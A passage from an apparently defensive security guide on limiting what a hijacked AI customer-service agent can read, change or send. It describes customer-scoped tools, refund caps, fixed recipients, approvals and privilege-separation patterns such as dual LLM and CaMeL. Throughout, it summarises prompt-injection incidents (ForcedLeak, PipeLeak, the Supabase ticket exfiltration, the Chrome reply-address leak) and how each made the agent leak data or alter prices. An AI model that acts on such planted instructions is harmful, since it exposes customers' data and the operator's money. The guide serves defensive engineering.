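The shop can start by removing find_customer. The identity check has already matched the sender to a customer, so the model doesn't need to search for one. Removing it alone doesn't much limit which records the agent can read, because get_orders still accepts any customer number. Someone who can steer the model could make it request orders for one customer number after another, as Tenable did with consecutive reservations.

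The shop therefore replaces get_orders with a tool that has no customer argument. In this sketch, "session" is the record that the shop's software keeps outside the context window.

```
# Before: the model chooses the customer
get_orders(customer_id):
    return crm.find(orders, where customer = customer_id)

# After: the model supplies nothing
get_my_orders():
    id = session.verified_customer_id
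    if id is missing or expired:
        return "Offer a login link"
    rows = database_for(id).find(
        open_orders,
        where customer = id,
        fields = [order_number, status, courier, delivery_date],
        limit = min(10, 30 - session.rows_returned))
    session.rows_returned += count(rows)
    return rows
```

The tool now has no field for a customer's name, so the model can't choose whose orders it returns, even if a message names another customer. The model can still call the tool at the wrong time or describe the result badly. A second tool for order history and addresses would work the same way but require stronger proof of identity, in line with the shop's table.

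The model can safely supply some arguments. In the example in Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, the customer gives an order number. The action finds the contact record for the verified customer ID, or stops with an error if there isn't one. It then retrieves that contact's orders and picks out the one with that number. A search for another customer's order number returns nothing, because the action searches only the verified customer's orders.

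A tool that looks up orders has to use the customer's verified ID in the query itself, not just check that the customer has passed verification. If it accepted any customer number, it would keep out strangers but let every verified customer read everyone else's orders.

Operators who connect ready-made tools should expect to add per-customer limits themselves. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of the public documentation for 4,626 tools that retrieve information. For 2,600 of them (56.2%), the documentation described no access control by document, row, field, user or role. Some of these tools may have controls that their developers didn't document, but an operator who can't find a per-customer limit in the documentation should assume that the tool will return whatever its credentials allow.

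### Enforcing the same limit in the database

If a developer forgets to restrict a new tool's queries to the current customer, the tool can return anyone's data. A row-level rule guards against this by putting the restriction in the database, which applies it to every query. A query for all orders then returns only the current customer's orders.

The database needs a reliable way to identify the current customer. In AWS's example, the agent's own account has no access to the table. For each request, the agent presents the user's signed login token to a credential service. The service copies the user's department from the token into temporary credentials, and the database refuses any request for another department's rows. The agent can't change the department because that would invalidate the token's signature. AWS says the pattern also works with other attributes, so the shop could use the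 customer number instead.

Row-level rules can fail without anyone noticing. Many databases exempt administrators' accounts from them, so a tool that logs in with such an account can read every row. Programs also tend to reuse open database connections. If the customer number is stored in the connection's settings, the code has to replace it before each request, or one customer's query may run under another's number.

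Knowledge bases may not offer an equivalent rule. AWS's product can filter documents by department, but the agent's code has to apply the filter on each search, so the protection is weaker. AWS suggests separate knowledge bases where a company needs stricter isolation. The shop could more simply keep documents about individual customers out of any knowledge base that the public agent searches.

### Fewer fields and fewer rows

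A customer asking about a parcel needs its status and delivery date. The old get_orders tool also returned addresses and delivery notes, which the new tool leaves out. Omitting the notes also guards against instructions planted in them, because untrusted input can't take effect in a conversation that never loads it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the amount of data a tool returns as a separate permission from which tools the agent has and which arguments it may use. The shop should list the fields a tool may return, as the sketch does. If it listed the forbidden fields instead, any field later added to the CRM would reach the model by default, including one for staff comments about the customer.

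The sketch also returns at most ten rows per call and 30 per conversation. Once each tool works for only one customer, these caps rarely affect an ordinary attack, but they limit the damage when something else fails. If a faulty query ignored the customer number, a conversation would expose at most 30 orders instead of the whole table. The shop should also count rows per customer per day, since an attacker can start a new conversation.

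A cap that is too low will annoy genuine customers. *Authorization Architectures* argues that tests of such limits should measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. The shop can look up how many open orders its customers usually have, set the cap above that, and send the few who exceed it to the order page on its website.

### Short-lived credentials and the Salesloft Drift theft

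None of these changes to the agent's tools helps if a thief steals a credential that can read the whole CRM, as happened in the August 2025 theft involving Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft.

Drift reached its customers' Salesforce systems with OAuth tokens, which let one program use another without a password. According to Salesloft's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems at AWS and took the tokens. When CyberScoop reported on the statement, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

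*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what followed. From 8 to 18 August, the thieves counted the accounts, opportunities, users and support cases in each company's Salesforce system, then exported records in bulk. In one query, they requested up to 10,000 cases. They searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

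The thieves had valid tokens, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft held the tokens, so every customer's Salesforce data was only as secure as Salesloft's cloud systems. Most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app.

Short-lived access tokens would have given limited protection because, The Hacker News reports, the thieves also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. A rule that accepted the tokens only from Drift's own servers might have helped more. Google linked 20 internet addresses to the thieves, 18 of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The rule would have blocked requests from those addresses, though perhaps not from someone already inside Drift's systems. Narrower permissions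 would also have reduced the loss. A company connecting a chat product should give it a separate account and check whether it needs to read every support case, particularly if customers include passwords in their cases.

A company that builds its own agent can avoid storing broad access tokens with it. AWS's temporary credentials expire after 15 minutes and cover one department. The shop could use credentials that last just as long but cover only one customer, so a thief who copied one could reach only that customer's records, and only until it expired.

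Some component still has to issue these credentials, and anyone who takes it over can issue one for any customer. It should therefore be a small program that never processes customers' messages. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a test of one such product. The agent's code named the service to call, and the product made the authenticated call without giving the agent a reusable credential. This protects against a leak like the one Beede found, but it would not have helped Drift's customers, because the thief took their tokens from the company that stored them.

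### What a hijacked agent can still reach

The steps protect against different failures. The counts below cover only reading orders; `update_contact` and `issue_refund` still accept any customer or order until the shop changes them too.

| State of the shop's agent | Customers within reach of a hijacked model | Customers exposed if a tool's code omits the customer condition | Customers within reach of a thief with the tool's credentials |
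|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Free search removed | 200,000, by trying customer numbers | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Order tool uses the verified ID | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Database enforces the same limit | 1 | 1 | Up to 200,000, if the thief can set the customer number |
| Credentials cover one customer for 15 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 per stolen credential |

If a logged-in customer gets past every instruction and classifier and can make the model call any tool that reads records, he gets only his own open orders, which the website would have shown him anyway. He may also learn the tools' names or get the agent to write something embarrassing. To copy the database, he would have to pass the identity check as each of the 200,000 customers. An attacker with ten stolen mailboxes could reach ten customers' records, or 0.005% of the database.

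This reasoning assumes that the attacker and the customer are the same person. The agent may also read text that a third party wrote, such as a courier's status update or a colleague's note on a business order. Any instructions in that text take effect in the customer's session, under the customer's verified ID, so every permission check passes. The agent can then send the customer's data to the attacker if it has a channel that reaches them.

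Each successful attack does much less damage than in the original design, where a single one could have started copying the whole database. But the damage can add up. Suppose a hostile text gets into courier updates that the agent reads for 5% of the shop's 3,000 daily messages, and steers the model 1% of the time. It would expose one or two customers a day (3,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1.5).

Tighter permissions can't remove this risk entirely. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which studies how agents pass authority to one another, proves that a monitor that ignores what data is sent, and how much, can't prevent leaks to an authorised destination that outsiders can see. A reply to a customer who has copied in somebody else goes to such a destination. The shop can reduce the risk by keeping third-party text out of the tools' results wherever the task allows, and by restricting where the agent can send data.

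### Unknown senders, business accounts and staff

An unverified sender should not be able to access any customer records through the agent. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) shows one way to do this in Agentforce, using a fictional resort as the example. Any guest can get activity details and weather forecasts. The actions that manage bookings become available only after verification, and the booking action takes the contact ID from the verification step. The agent also shouldn't reveal whether an email address belongs to a customer. It can reply in the same words whether or not the address is on file, and send a login link only if it is.

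Access is harder to limit for business accounts, because one customer may be a company with many contacts. Suppose a firm with 40 contacts places 600 orders a year with the shop. If the verified ID stands for the firm, any contact can read all 600 orders and any attached invoices. If it stands for the person, each contact sees only 15 orders on average, but the purchasing manager can't see the colleagues' orders she needs to do her job.

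The software should keep two identifiers, one for the person and one for the firm. Salesforce notes that a logged-in session on a customer site can supply both a contact ID and an account ID. The shop can then show each contact their own orders by default and let the firm name the people who may see all of the firm's orders. A matching email domain shouldn't be enough to grant that wider access, because interns and contractors have one too. A consultant who buys for two firms should choose between them on the website, where ordinary code can check that she belongs to both.

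A staff assistant may need any customer's record, but it seldom needs many at once. Each day, an employee who handles 60 cases needs 0.03% of the shop's 200,000 records. The employee can therefore do the searching, while the assistant reads only the record the employee has open. For questions about sales trends, a tool can return totals instead of customer records.

Running the assistant under the employee's own account is a sensible start, but employees often have far more access than one task requires. Glean, which sells workplace agents, makes this point in *Agent identity*. Its agents have the permissions of whoever runs them by default, but an administrator can instead give an agent a separate identity with permissions chosen for the task. That identity is again a service account, which could give a junior employee access they don't otherwise have. It is safer to limit the agent to access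 that the employee already has and the task permits.

Willison (2025) recounts an attack scenario, described by the security company General Analysis, in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets from a database hosted by Supabase. The assistant logs in with an account that bypasses all of the database's row-level rules. One ticket contains instructions from the customer who submitted it, and the assistant may run them as database commands. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the planted text directed the assistant to copy private data into a field that the attacker could read. If the account had been able to read only tickets, the assistant could not have read the other tables.

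### Settings in Agentforce, Copilot Studio and ServiceNow

An Agentforce service agent uses the same user account for every customer. Salesforce's sharing rules can therefore block the agent from whole categories of record, but they can't give it different access for each customer. The administrator should give the account as few permissions as possible. Obsidian Security, which sells protection for business software, warns against permissions such as "View All", which can show revenue figures to an employee who only wanted to look up a customer.

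The actions have to enforce the limit for each customer. Salesforce requires the following of developers who publish actions for service agents that handle private data, and the same steps suit a company's own actions:

- Take the customer's identity from the VerifiedCustomerId variable, using the "Assign a Variable" option.
- Switch off "Collect data from user" for any input that holds a record ID, object name or field name.
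- Return an error if the ID is empty or matches no customer.
- Limit all data that the action reads, changes or returns to that customer.

An administrator should also check how each Salesforce flow (an automated sequence of steps) is set to run. A flow set to "System Context Without Sharing" can reach records that the agent's account can't. A flow may legitimately need this setting, but then only its own conditions limit which records it can reach.

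According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio agents can use either the builder's credentials or the end user's by default. An administrator can block the builder's credentials with the "Control maker credential options" setting, which is under the environment's product feature settings in the Power Platform admin centre. The block applies immediately to every agent in the environment, and users then have to sign in to each connected service themselves. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio gives 25 August 2026 as the setting's general release date.

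Agents that start on an event fail if the builder's credentials are unavailable, because nobody is present to sign in. A shop whose agent answers incoming email would therefore have to leave those credentials available. It can still create the connection under a dedicated account with narrow access, and have the code behind the tool check the verified ID.

ServiceNow separates who may start an agent from what the agent can reach. An administrator can open an agent to certain roles, all logged-in users or the public, according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*. *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* stresses that this choice doesn't limit the agent's access once it is running. The AI-generated summary on another ServiceNow page, *Permissions-based access control*, could easily mislead readers because it states that the lists controlling who may start an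 agent also define which data the agent can access.

The "user identity" setting determines the agent's access. By default, the agent is a "dynamic user" and takes on the roles of whoever started it. As an "AI user", it has a fixed set of roles, like a service account. For dynamic users, an administrator also has to approve a list of roles, and the agent gets only the user's roles that are on that list, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*. If an administrator with every role asks a ticket-sorting agent to process a hostile ticket, the agent can run with the ticket role alone. This would probably have prevented the agent in AppOmni's test from granting someone the administrator role, although the agent could still have read any ticket open to the ticket role.

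ServiceNow's role masking doesn't apply to agents that run as AI users. An administrator can also turn it off for other agents by ticking "allow all roles", which ServiceNow advises against. Role masking limits access by role, not by individual customer. A public agent that runs as an AI user therefore needs an account with very few roles, and its tools need to restrict each query to the verified customer.

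## Limiting what the agent can change and where it can send data

The new order tool limits what a hijacked agent can read, but `update_contact` and `issue_refund` still accept any customer or order, and `send_email` accepts any recipient. As with reading, the first fix is to have each tool identify the customer by the verified customer ID, so a message can't trigger a change to another customer's account.

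The agent can do harm even when it acts on the right account. A thief may be writing from a stolen mailbox, or a courier update planted by an attacker may be steering the model. A customer who is who they say they are may also talk the agent into paying more than the shop owes.

### Sorting actions by what they can cost

Salesforce divides actions into public and private to determine who may start them. But it puts purchases and appointments in the same private class, although a wrong appointment usually costs much less than a wrong purchase. The shop should decide how freely the agent may act based on whether the action can be undone and how much the shop could lose from one mistake.

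| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Loss from one bad call | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question | Yes, with a correction | Embarrassment | None beyond the usual filters |
| Send a customer's order details | No, once someone has read them | One customer's privacy | Code chooses the recipient |
| Change the delivery address | Until the parcel leaves | One parcel | Identity check, notice, no changes after packing |
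| Change the email address or phone number | Yes, but not what a thief did meanwhile | The whole account | One-time code, notice, waiting period |
| Refund up to $100 | Rarely | $100 | Rules and caps in code |
| Refund more than $100 | Rarely | The price of the order | An employee's approval |
| Email anyone else | No | A deceptive message in the shop's name | Remove the tool |

The code should refuse anything not on the list. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, call this refusal by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents. A separate program, called a policy engine, checks each tool call by considering what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong. They name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as suitable engines. A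 shop with five tools can put the same checks in the tools' own code, while a company with dozens of agents would probably want all its rules in one place.

Rittenhouse and Johnson's rule sends high-impact actions to a person regardless of the system's confidence score, and lets low-impact ones run unattended when confidence is high. The first part is safer because a customer's message can influence the score if the model producing it has read the message. The shop should therefore classify actions by type and amount, which ordinary code can check.

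### The refund tool

The old `issue_refund` let the model set the refund amount. The same mistake let a chat message cut the price of a trip to zero in Tenable's test. In the replacement, the model specifies only the order and the item, and the code determines the amount and issues the refund.

```
refund_item(order_number, item):
    id = session.verified_customer_id
    if id is missing or expired:
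        return "Offer a login link"
    order = database_for(id).find(orders, where number = order_number)
    if order is missing, or arrived over 30 days ago,
       or item is not in order, or item already refunded:
        return "Explain the returns policy"
    amount = price the customer paid for item
    if amount would exceed a cap:
        add the request to the employees' queue
        return "An employee will decide"
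    record amount against the caps
    pay amount to the order's original payment method
```

Salesforce advises developers to treat all model output as untrusted and to check its length, characters and numerical range before other code uses it. Here, the tool should also reject any order number that contains anything but digits.

Sending refunds only to the original payment method removes most of a thief's reason to impersonate a customer, because the money goes back to that customer's card. It doesn't stop customers who want a refund but intend to keep the goods. If the shop waited until its warehouse had scanned the return, persuading the agent would be almost pointless, but honest customers would wait days for their money. Requiring the scan only for expensive items is a reasonable compromise.

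### Refund caps per order and per day

Suppose the shop lets the agent refund at most $100 per order, $100 per customer per day and $3,000 per day in total. The shop receives 60 genuine refund requests a day. Of these, 54 are for less than $100 and average $40, so the agent normally pays out $2,160 a day (54 × $40). The other six go to an employee.

The table shows the most the shop could lose to hijacked conversations if every customer involved had three eligible orders, each with a $100 item and a $150 item.

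| Rules in force | One customer | 100 customers in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool | Whatever the payment system accepts | Whatever the payment system accepts |
| Own eligible orders, at the price paid | $750 | $75,000 |
| Also $100 per order | $300 | $30,000 |
| Also $100 per customer per day | $100 | $10,000 |
| Also $3,000 per day in total | $100 | $3,000 |

With the one or two hijacked conversations a day estimated in the courier example, the customer cap provides most of the protection and the shop never reaches the daily total. The daily total matters when the wording of an attack spreads or a programming error makes every order look eligible. It also limits the loss while nobody is watching, to at most $9,000 over a three-day weekend.

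An attacker who uses up the daily total just after midnight blocks automatic refunds for everyone else until the next day. Requests above the total should therefore go to the employees' queue instead of being refused. The cap per customer makes this attack harder, since using up the $3,000 total takes at least 30 customers' accounts.

The order cap must count all refunds on an order together, or the agent could exceed it by refunding one item at a time. The code must also check the totals and record the new refund in a single database operation. Otherwise, it could check the day's total for two conversations before recording either refund, and approve both even if together they exceed the daily limit.

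### Delays and notices when contact details change

An attacker who gets the agent to change a customer's email address receives the customer's later mail, including one-time codes. At the 2025 Black Hat conference, Zenity used crafted CRM entries to redirect customer contacts in Salesforce Einstein to an attacker's domains, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

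The shop already requires a one-time code sent to the existing contact details before it changes an email address or phone number. A 72-hour delay adds protection if a thief can read that code. The software sends a notice to every old address and number on file, with a link that cancels the change, and keeps using the old details for codes and order mail until the delay ends. If the thief controls the customer's mailbox, the notice to the phone may still reach the customer.

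The delay will irritate people whose old mailbox is about to close. If 15 customers a day change their details, about 45 will be waiting at any time, and an employee can help the few who can't wait. The shop can also stop automatic changes and alert someone after 50 changes in a day, which is well above the normal number.

The shop needs the old values to reverse bad changes. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend backups that nobody can alter, kept in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. A hijacked agent that could edit the history as well as the record could destroy the evidence along with the data.

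A waiting period doesn't suit a change of delivery address, because the parcel may leave within hours. The shop instead relies on the identity check and a notice, and refuses changes once the warehouse has packed the order.

### Who receives the reply

The shop can replace `send_email` with `reply_to_customer`, which accepts only the message text, so the model cannot set the recipient, CC or reply-to address. The code takes the recipient from the ticket record, where the identity check stored the customer's email address on file.

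Ayoub and De Ceukelaire received a victim's data by copying themselves on a forged email, so the shop's code should leave everyone copied on a message off the reply. A customer who wants her husband to see the answer can forward it. For business accounts, the code can add colleagues the customer's firm has named in advance.

The recipient's address can carry data. In another test, hidden text in an email made the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser put a case number into the reply address, after a plus sign. The attacker's mailbox received the reply along with a one-time code. Chrome's vulnerability programme marked the report "Won't Fix". A check of the message body alone would miss the case number, but preventing the agent from writing addresses would stop this kind of leak.

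Some jobs require the agent to send data to another recipient. For example, if the agent has to report a lost parcel, the shop can build a tool that sends the courier a fixed form containing only the parcel number.

The code has no address on file for unverified senders, so it has to reply to the address in the message, which may belong to someone else. Those replies should contain only prepared answers and never quote the incoming message, because an attacker could otherwise use the shop to send their own text to a stranger.

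### Chat transcripts that carry an attacker's text

An attacker can send text through a chat transcript in the same way. Many chat windows let visitors request a copy of the conversation by email. The email comes from the company's address and contains the whole chat, including anything the visitor wrote or got the agent to write. If visitors can enter any recipient, an attacker can send someone else a deceptive message from that address.

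Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say most security teams would classify this as useful information rather than an urgent flaw. That seems fair for a chatbot that has no customer data, since no data leaks. But people learn to check whether a message is really from the company, and this message passes that check because the company did send it. The problem deserves a prompt fix at a shop that regularly emails customers about payments.

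Other automated messages can have the same weakness. Tenable's *New to Chatbots?* describes attacks on sales chatbots that schedule meetings, and the company says it has observed these attacks in the wild. An attacker who guesses the addresses of a company's staff or mailing lists can send them calendar invitations in a salesperson's name, with the attacker's own text in the notes.

Limiting how often the function runs helps only a little. The chatbot supplier SiteSpeak allows three transcripts per visitor per hour, according to its *Send Transcript*. This limit prevents a flood of mail, but a single message may be enough to deceive someone. When a visitor types an address, the product also saves it to that visitor's contact record. A company using such a feature should keep these addresses out of the fields its identity check relies on, because nobody has verified them.

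The shop should email transcripts only to logged-in customers, at their address on file. It could instead send them a fixed message with a link to the transcript, which they must log in to read. This keeps the conversation out of the email. Anonymous visitors can download a copy in the chat window.

### Links, images and the list of allowed domains

Restricting who the agent can send messages to doesn't stop data leaving through a link or image in the reply. An image is more dangerous than a link because a mail program or browser may load it as soon as someone opens the message.

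The shop's agent doesn't need to write web addresses. Its replies can be plain text, and code can remove any image or address the model produces. When a customer needs the returns page, the model can choose "returns page" from a menu, and the code inserts the link. This also prevents the model from adding data to the end of a legitimate address.

An agent that has to cite many outside pages needs a list of allowed domains. Salesforce began enforcing such a list, called Trusted URLs, after the ForcedLeak flaw. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce was enforcing the list by 8 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The update was mandatory for Agentforce and Salesforce's Einstein AI. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every outside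 domain their agents needed or face disruption.

That is a sensible default, but it gives a busy administrator a reason to add domains generously. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* shows how an entry can be broader than it looks. Coworker removes web addresses until an administrator approves them, and the instructions use docs.google.com as an example. A company that keeps its files there needs the entry, but anyone can create a form on the same domain. On a public agent's list, the entry would also allow a link to an attacker's form.

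The list should name exact servers where possible, because approving a whole domain also approves subdomains the company may have forgotten. Each entry needs a reason, a responsible employee and the domain's expiry date. ForcedLeak sent data out through a lapsed domain, so the employee should check regularly that each domain still belongs to the organisation the company meant to trust. The company can renew its own domains automatically but not a supplier's, so it should remove a supplier's entry when it stops using that supplier.

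The list also has to cover name lookups, which SalesBleed used to get data past Trusted URLs. The shop's code should remove unapproved addresses from the reply before anything displays it. The server that runs the agent's tools should also look up and contact only approved names, in case a tool tries to fetch an address itself.

Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend filters that remove personal data from outgoing messages. These filters are less useful for customer-service replies than for most other channels, because a reply is supposed to contain the customer's own data. Code can still hold back a reply that contains another customer's email address or phone number. This check would catch accidental leaks, but an attacker could evade it by having the model spell the number out in words.

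### Who confirms an action in Agentforce

If rules alone can't make an action safe, the company can require a person to confirm it before the agent proceeds, and the choice of person matters a great deal.

The confirmations that Salesforce switched on in August 2025 apply even to minor actions, such as adding a comment to a case. Salesforce warned that service agents would ask for confirmation more often as a result. It also tells developers to turn on the "Require user confirmation" setting for any custom action that changes data or sends email.

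When an agent asks the user to confirm an action, the person in the conversation decides. In PipeLeak, that person was an employee, who could have noticed an email to an unknown address. With a public customer-service agent, it is the customer. Confirmation lets an honest customer refuse if a planted delivery note tells the agent to cancel their order, but it doesn't stop a customer who is the attacker, because they will approve the action. A company that reads "human in the loop" in a product description should therefore ask the vendor whether that human is the customer or an employee.

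After PipeLeak, Salesforce reportedly made confirmation the default for email actions too, but the statement Claw Times relayed doesn't establish that the change covers all existing agents or the email actions that companies built themselves. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* warns that custom actions can still send email without confirmation unless the operator turns it on for each one. An administrator should check this setting on every action that sends email.

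Confirmation may also depend on where people use the agent. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools* describes a default that pauses any tool that creates or changes data, but only in interactive sessions of Glean's web app. This default did not change how agents behave in Slack and Microsoft Teams. An operator who tested only the web app could wrongly assume the agent pauses everywhere.

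### What an employee's approval costs and what it stops

An employee's approval can stop an attack by the customer, but employees' time is expensive. The earlier estimate of eight hours a day for the shop's 3,000 messages allowed ten seconds per reply. If employees also checked the customer's record, each reply might take 30 seconds, for a total of 25 hours a day, or more than three full-time jobs. Costello, who got ServiceNow's agents to recruit one another, calls a human in the loop "the only way to fix" that problem, but concedes in AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* that it would undercut the automation.

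The shop can avoid most of this review work by sending only some actions for approval. Obsidian Security's *Human-in-the-Loop Agent Approvals* (2026) recommends approval when an action is ambiguous, irreversible or above a damage threshold, and fixed rules for the rest. If disputes over missing parcels and other exceptions added 20 decisions a day to the shop's six large refunds, staff would spend 52 minutes a day on the 26 decisions, at two minutes each. Customers whose requests need approval may also have to wait until morning if they write in the evening.

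A short queue also reduces fatigue. If one message in 10,000 is hostile, as before, an employee who had to review every message would be right to approve almost all of them, and would get into the habit of approving without reading. If each hostile message, about one every three days, led to a request in the short queue, roughly one request in 87 would be hostile (26 requests a day ÷ 0.3 hostile requests a day), and the employee would have four times as long to examine each one. Hostile requests would still be rare enough to miss, so the caps should also apply to approved refunds, with higher limits.

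Employee approval works best when the action itself looks wrong, such as a refund on an order the courier delivered yesterday. It does little against a convincing lie, because the employee may have no better evidence than the agent had.

Attackers can also mislead reviewers about what the agent read. The approval screen should therefore show the exact action, amount and recipient from the pending tool call, next to the source record from the shop's own database. The model's summary isn't enough, because the text that influenced the model could also influence the summary. Obsidian recommends telling approvers which service account the agent used. The screen should display the draft as plain text, because in ForcedLeak, data leaked when an employee's screen tried to load an image.

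The approval must apply only to what the employee saw. Alokrm's *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* recommends that software tie each approval to the user, target, arguments and destination, and keep the approval record outside any text the model controls. If the model later changes a $140 refund to $410, the software finds no approval for $410 and refuses. The fake approval that got Ayoub and De Ceukelaire a $4,200 refund would also fail, because it existed only as text in an email. Each approval should work once and expire within the hour, so nobody can reuse it after the order has changed.

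## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions about tools

Caps, fixed recipients and approvals limit the damage a hijacked model can do, but the same model still reads the customer's message and chooses which tool to call. A company can separate these two jobs so that the message has little influence over the tools, even if a model follows instructions in it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to tell whether an agent needs this kind of separation. It names three properties:

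- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three and can't be restarted with an empty context window, the agent should run only with human approval or another reliable form of supervision.

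The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes to records.

A public support agent normally has all three properties, since it reads strangers' messages, looks up customer records and sends replies. Which property it can give up depends on the deployment.

| Deployment | What it can give up | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that only answers questions | Private data: it has no connection to the CRM | Wrong or embarrassing answers |
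| Assistant for employees | Acting and sending: it drafts, and an employee carries out the action | An employee who approves without reading |
| Agent that replies and acts alone | None completely | All three properties, each of which the company has to narrow |

Meta's example of a public agent is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds a user's private information. Meta restricts the assistant's third property by asking a person to confirm every booking or payment, and by stopping the assistant from visiting web addresses it has made up. These restrictions work against a hostile web page but, like Agentforce's user confirmations, not against a hostile customer.

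The example shop can mainly limit the private data its agent can reach, as its new order tool does. Strictly speaking, the agent still has all three properties, which matters whenever it reads a courier update or other third-party text.

Agents can also change which properties they have partway through a session. For example, a staff assistant could research a prospective customer on the web, then lose web access before it opens the CRM. Meta concedes that some useful agents won't fit the rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive. An agent that answers email overnight is one example.

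### Six ways to separate reading from acting

Researchers from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes six patterns for building narrower agents that can work safely. The principle behind them is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

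In the **action selector** pattern, the model matches a request to one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A support bot might send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings. Text planted in an order record can't steer the model, because the model never sees the record.

In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry can't add a step, though they can change what the email says.

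In the **map-reduce** pattern, a separate model call reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can make the answer about that file wrong, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files.

Willison proposed the **dual LLM** pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable by name without seeing its contents, and ordinary code fills in the value when a tool needs it.

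**Code-then-execute.** The privileged model writes a complete program instead of a list of steps. CaMeL, described below, works this way.

In **context minimisation**, the software deletes text from the context window once it has served its purpose. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the agent into a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query, removes the customer's message, and writes the reply from the query's results.

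The paper applies these patterns to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. A simple filter that rejects off-topic messages doesn't work well, because an attacker can put a furniture question and an unrelated request in the same message, and the filter can only accept or reject the whole message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector that compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs one that is similar enough. An attacker may be able to manipulate the comparison, but can only trigger another approved request. However, the bot also turns away genuine requests that nobody thought to list. If a model has to tidy up the result before the customer sees it, context minimisation prevents that model from seeing the customer's wording.

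The retailer in this case has an easier problem than many real companies. The paper assumes that a login or a limit on the session keeps customers out of each other's orders, and that the company's own data is fairly safe if it excludes product reviews. It therefore treats off-topic answers as the biggest problem. The shop's original agent meets neither condition because it has no identity check and its order records contain delivery notes that customers typed.

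### Passing on restricted fields

A practical drawback of the dual-LLM pattern is that the privileged model can't base its actions on a message's contents if it has no access to the message.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold an attacker's sentence. The design also limits the length of any list of values, because an attacker could otherwise encode text in a long series of numbers.

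In their online shopping agent, the quarantined model reduces each product review to two whole numbers that rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The model that makes the purchase receives only these numbers. The researchers report that the attack success rate fell to zero in this case study and two others, a calendar assistant and an agent that fixes software bugs.

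This guarantee covers instructions hidden in untrusted text, but not false information. A fake review can still get a score of ten, and Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading inputs from their threat model. The gap is serious for customer service because somebody else's order number is still a valid number, so code has to check it against the verified customer ID.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. It suits an assistant whose user the company trusts. Suppose an employee at the shop asks the assistant to send Friday's packing list to the courier's new contact, whose address is in the courier's latest email. CaMeL would turn this request into a short program, roughly as follows.

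```
message = get_latest_email(sender = "courier")
address = quarantined_model("Find the new contact's address",
                            message, type = email_address)
document = get_file("Friday packing list")
send_email(recipient = address, attachment = document)
```

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes the program in a restricted form of Python.
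2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a value of the stated type.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Labels carry over to anything computed from the value, so `address` inherits the label of the courier's email.
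5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. The policy for `send_email` might accept only known recipients and ask the employee about any others.

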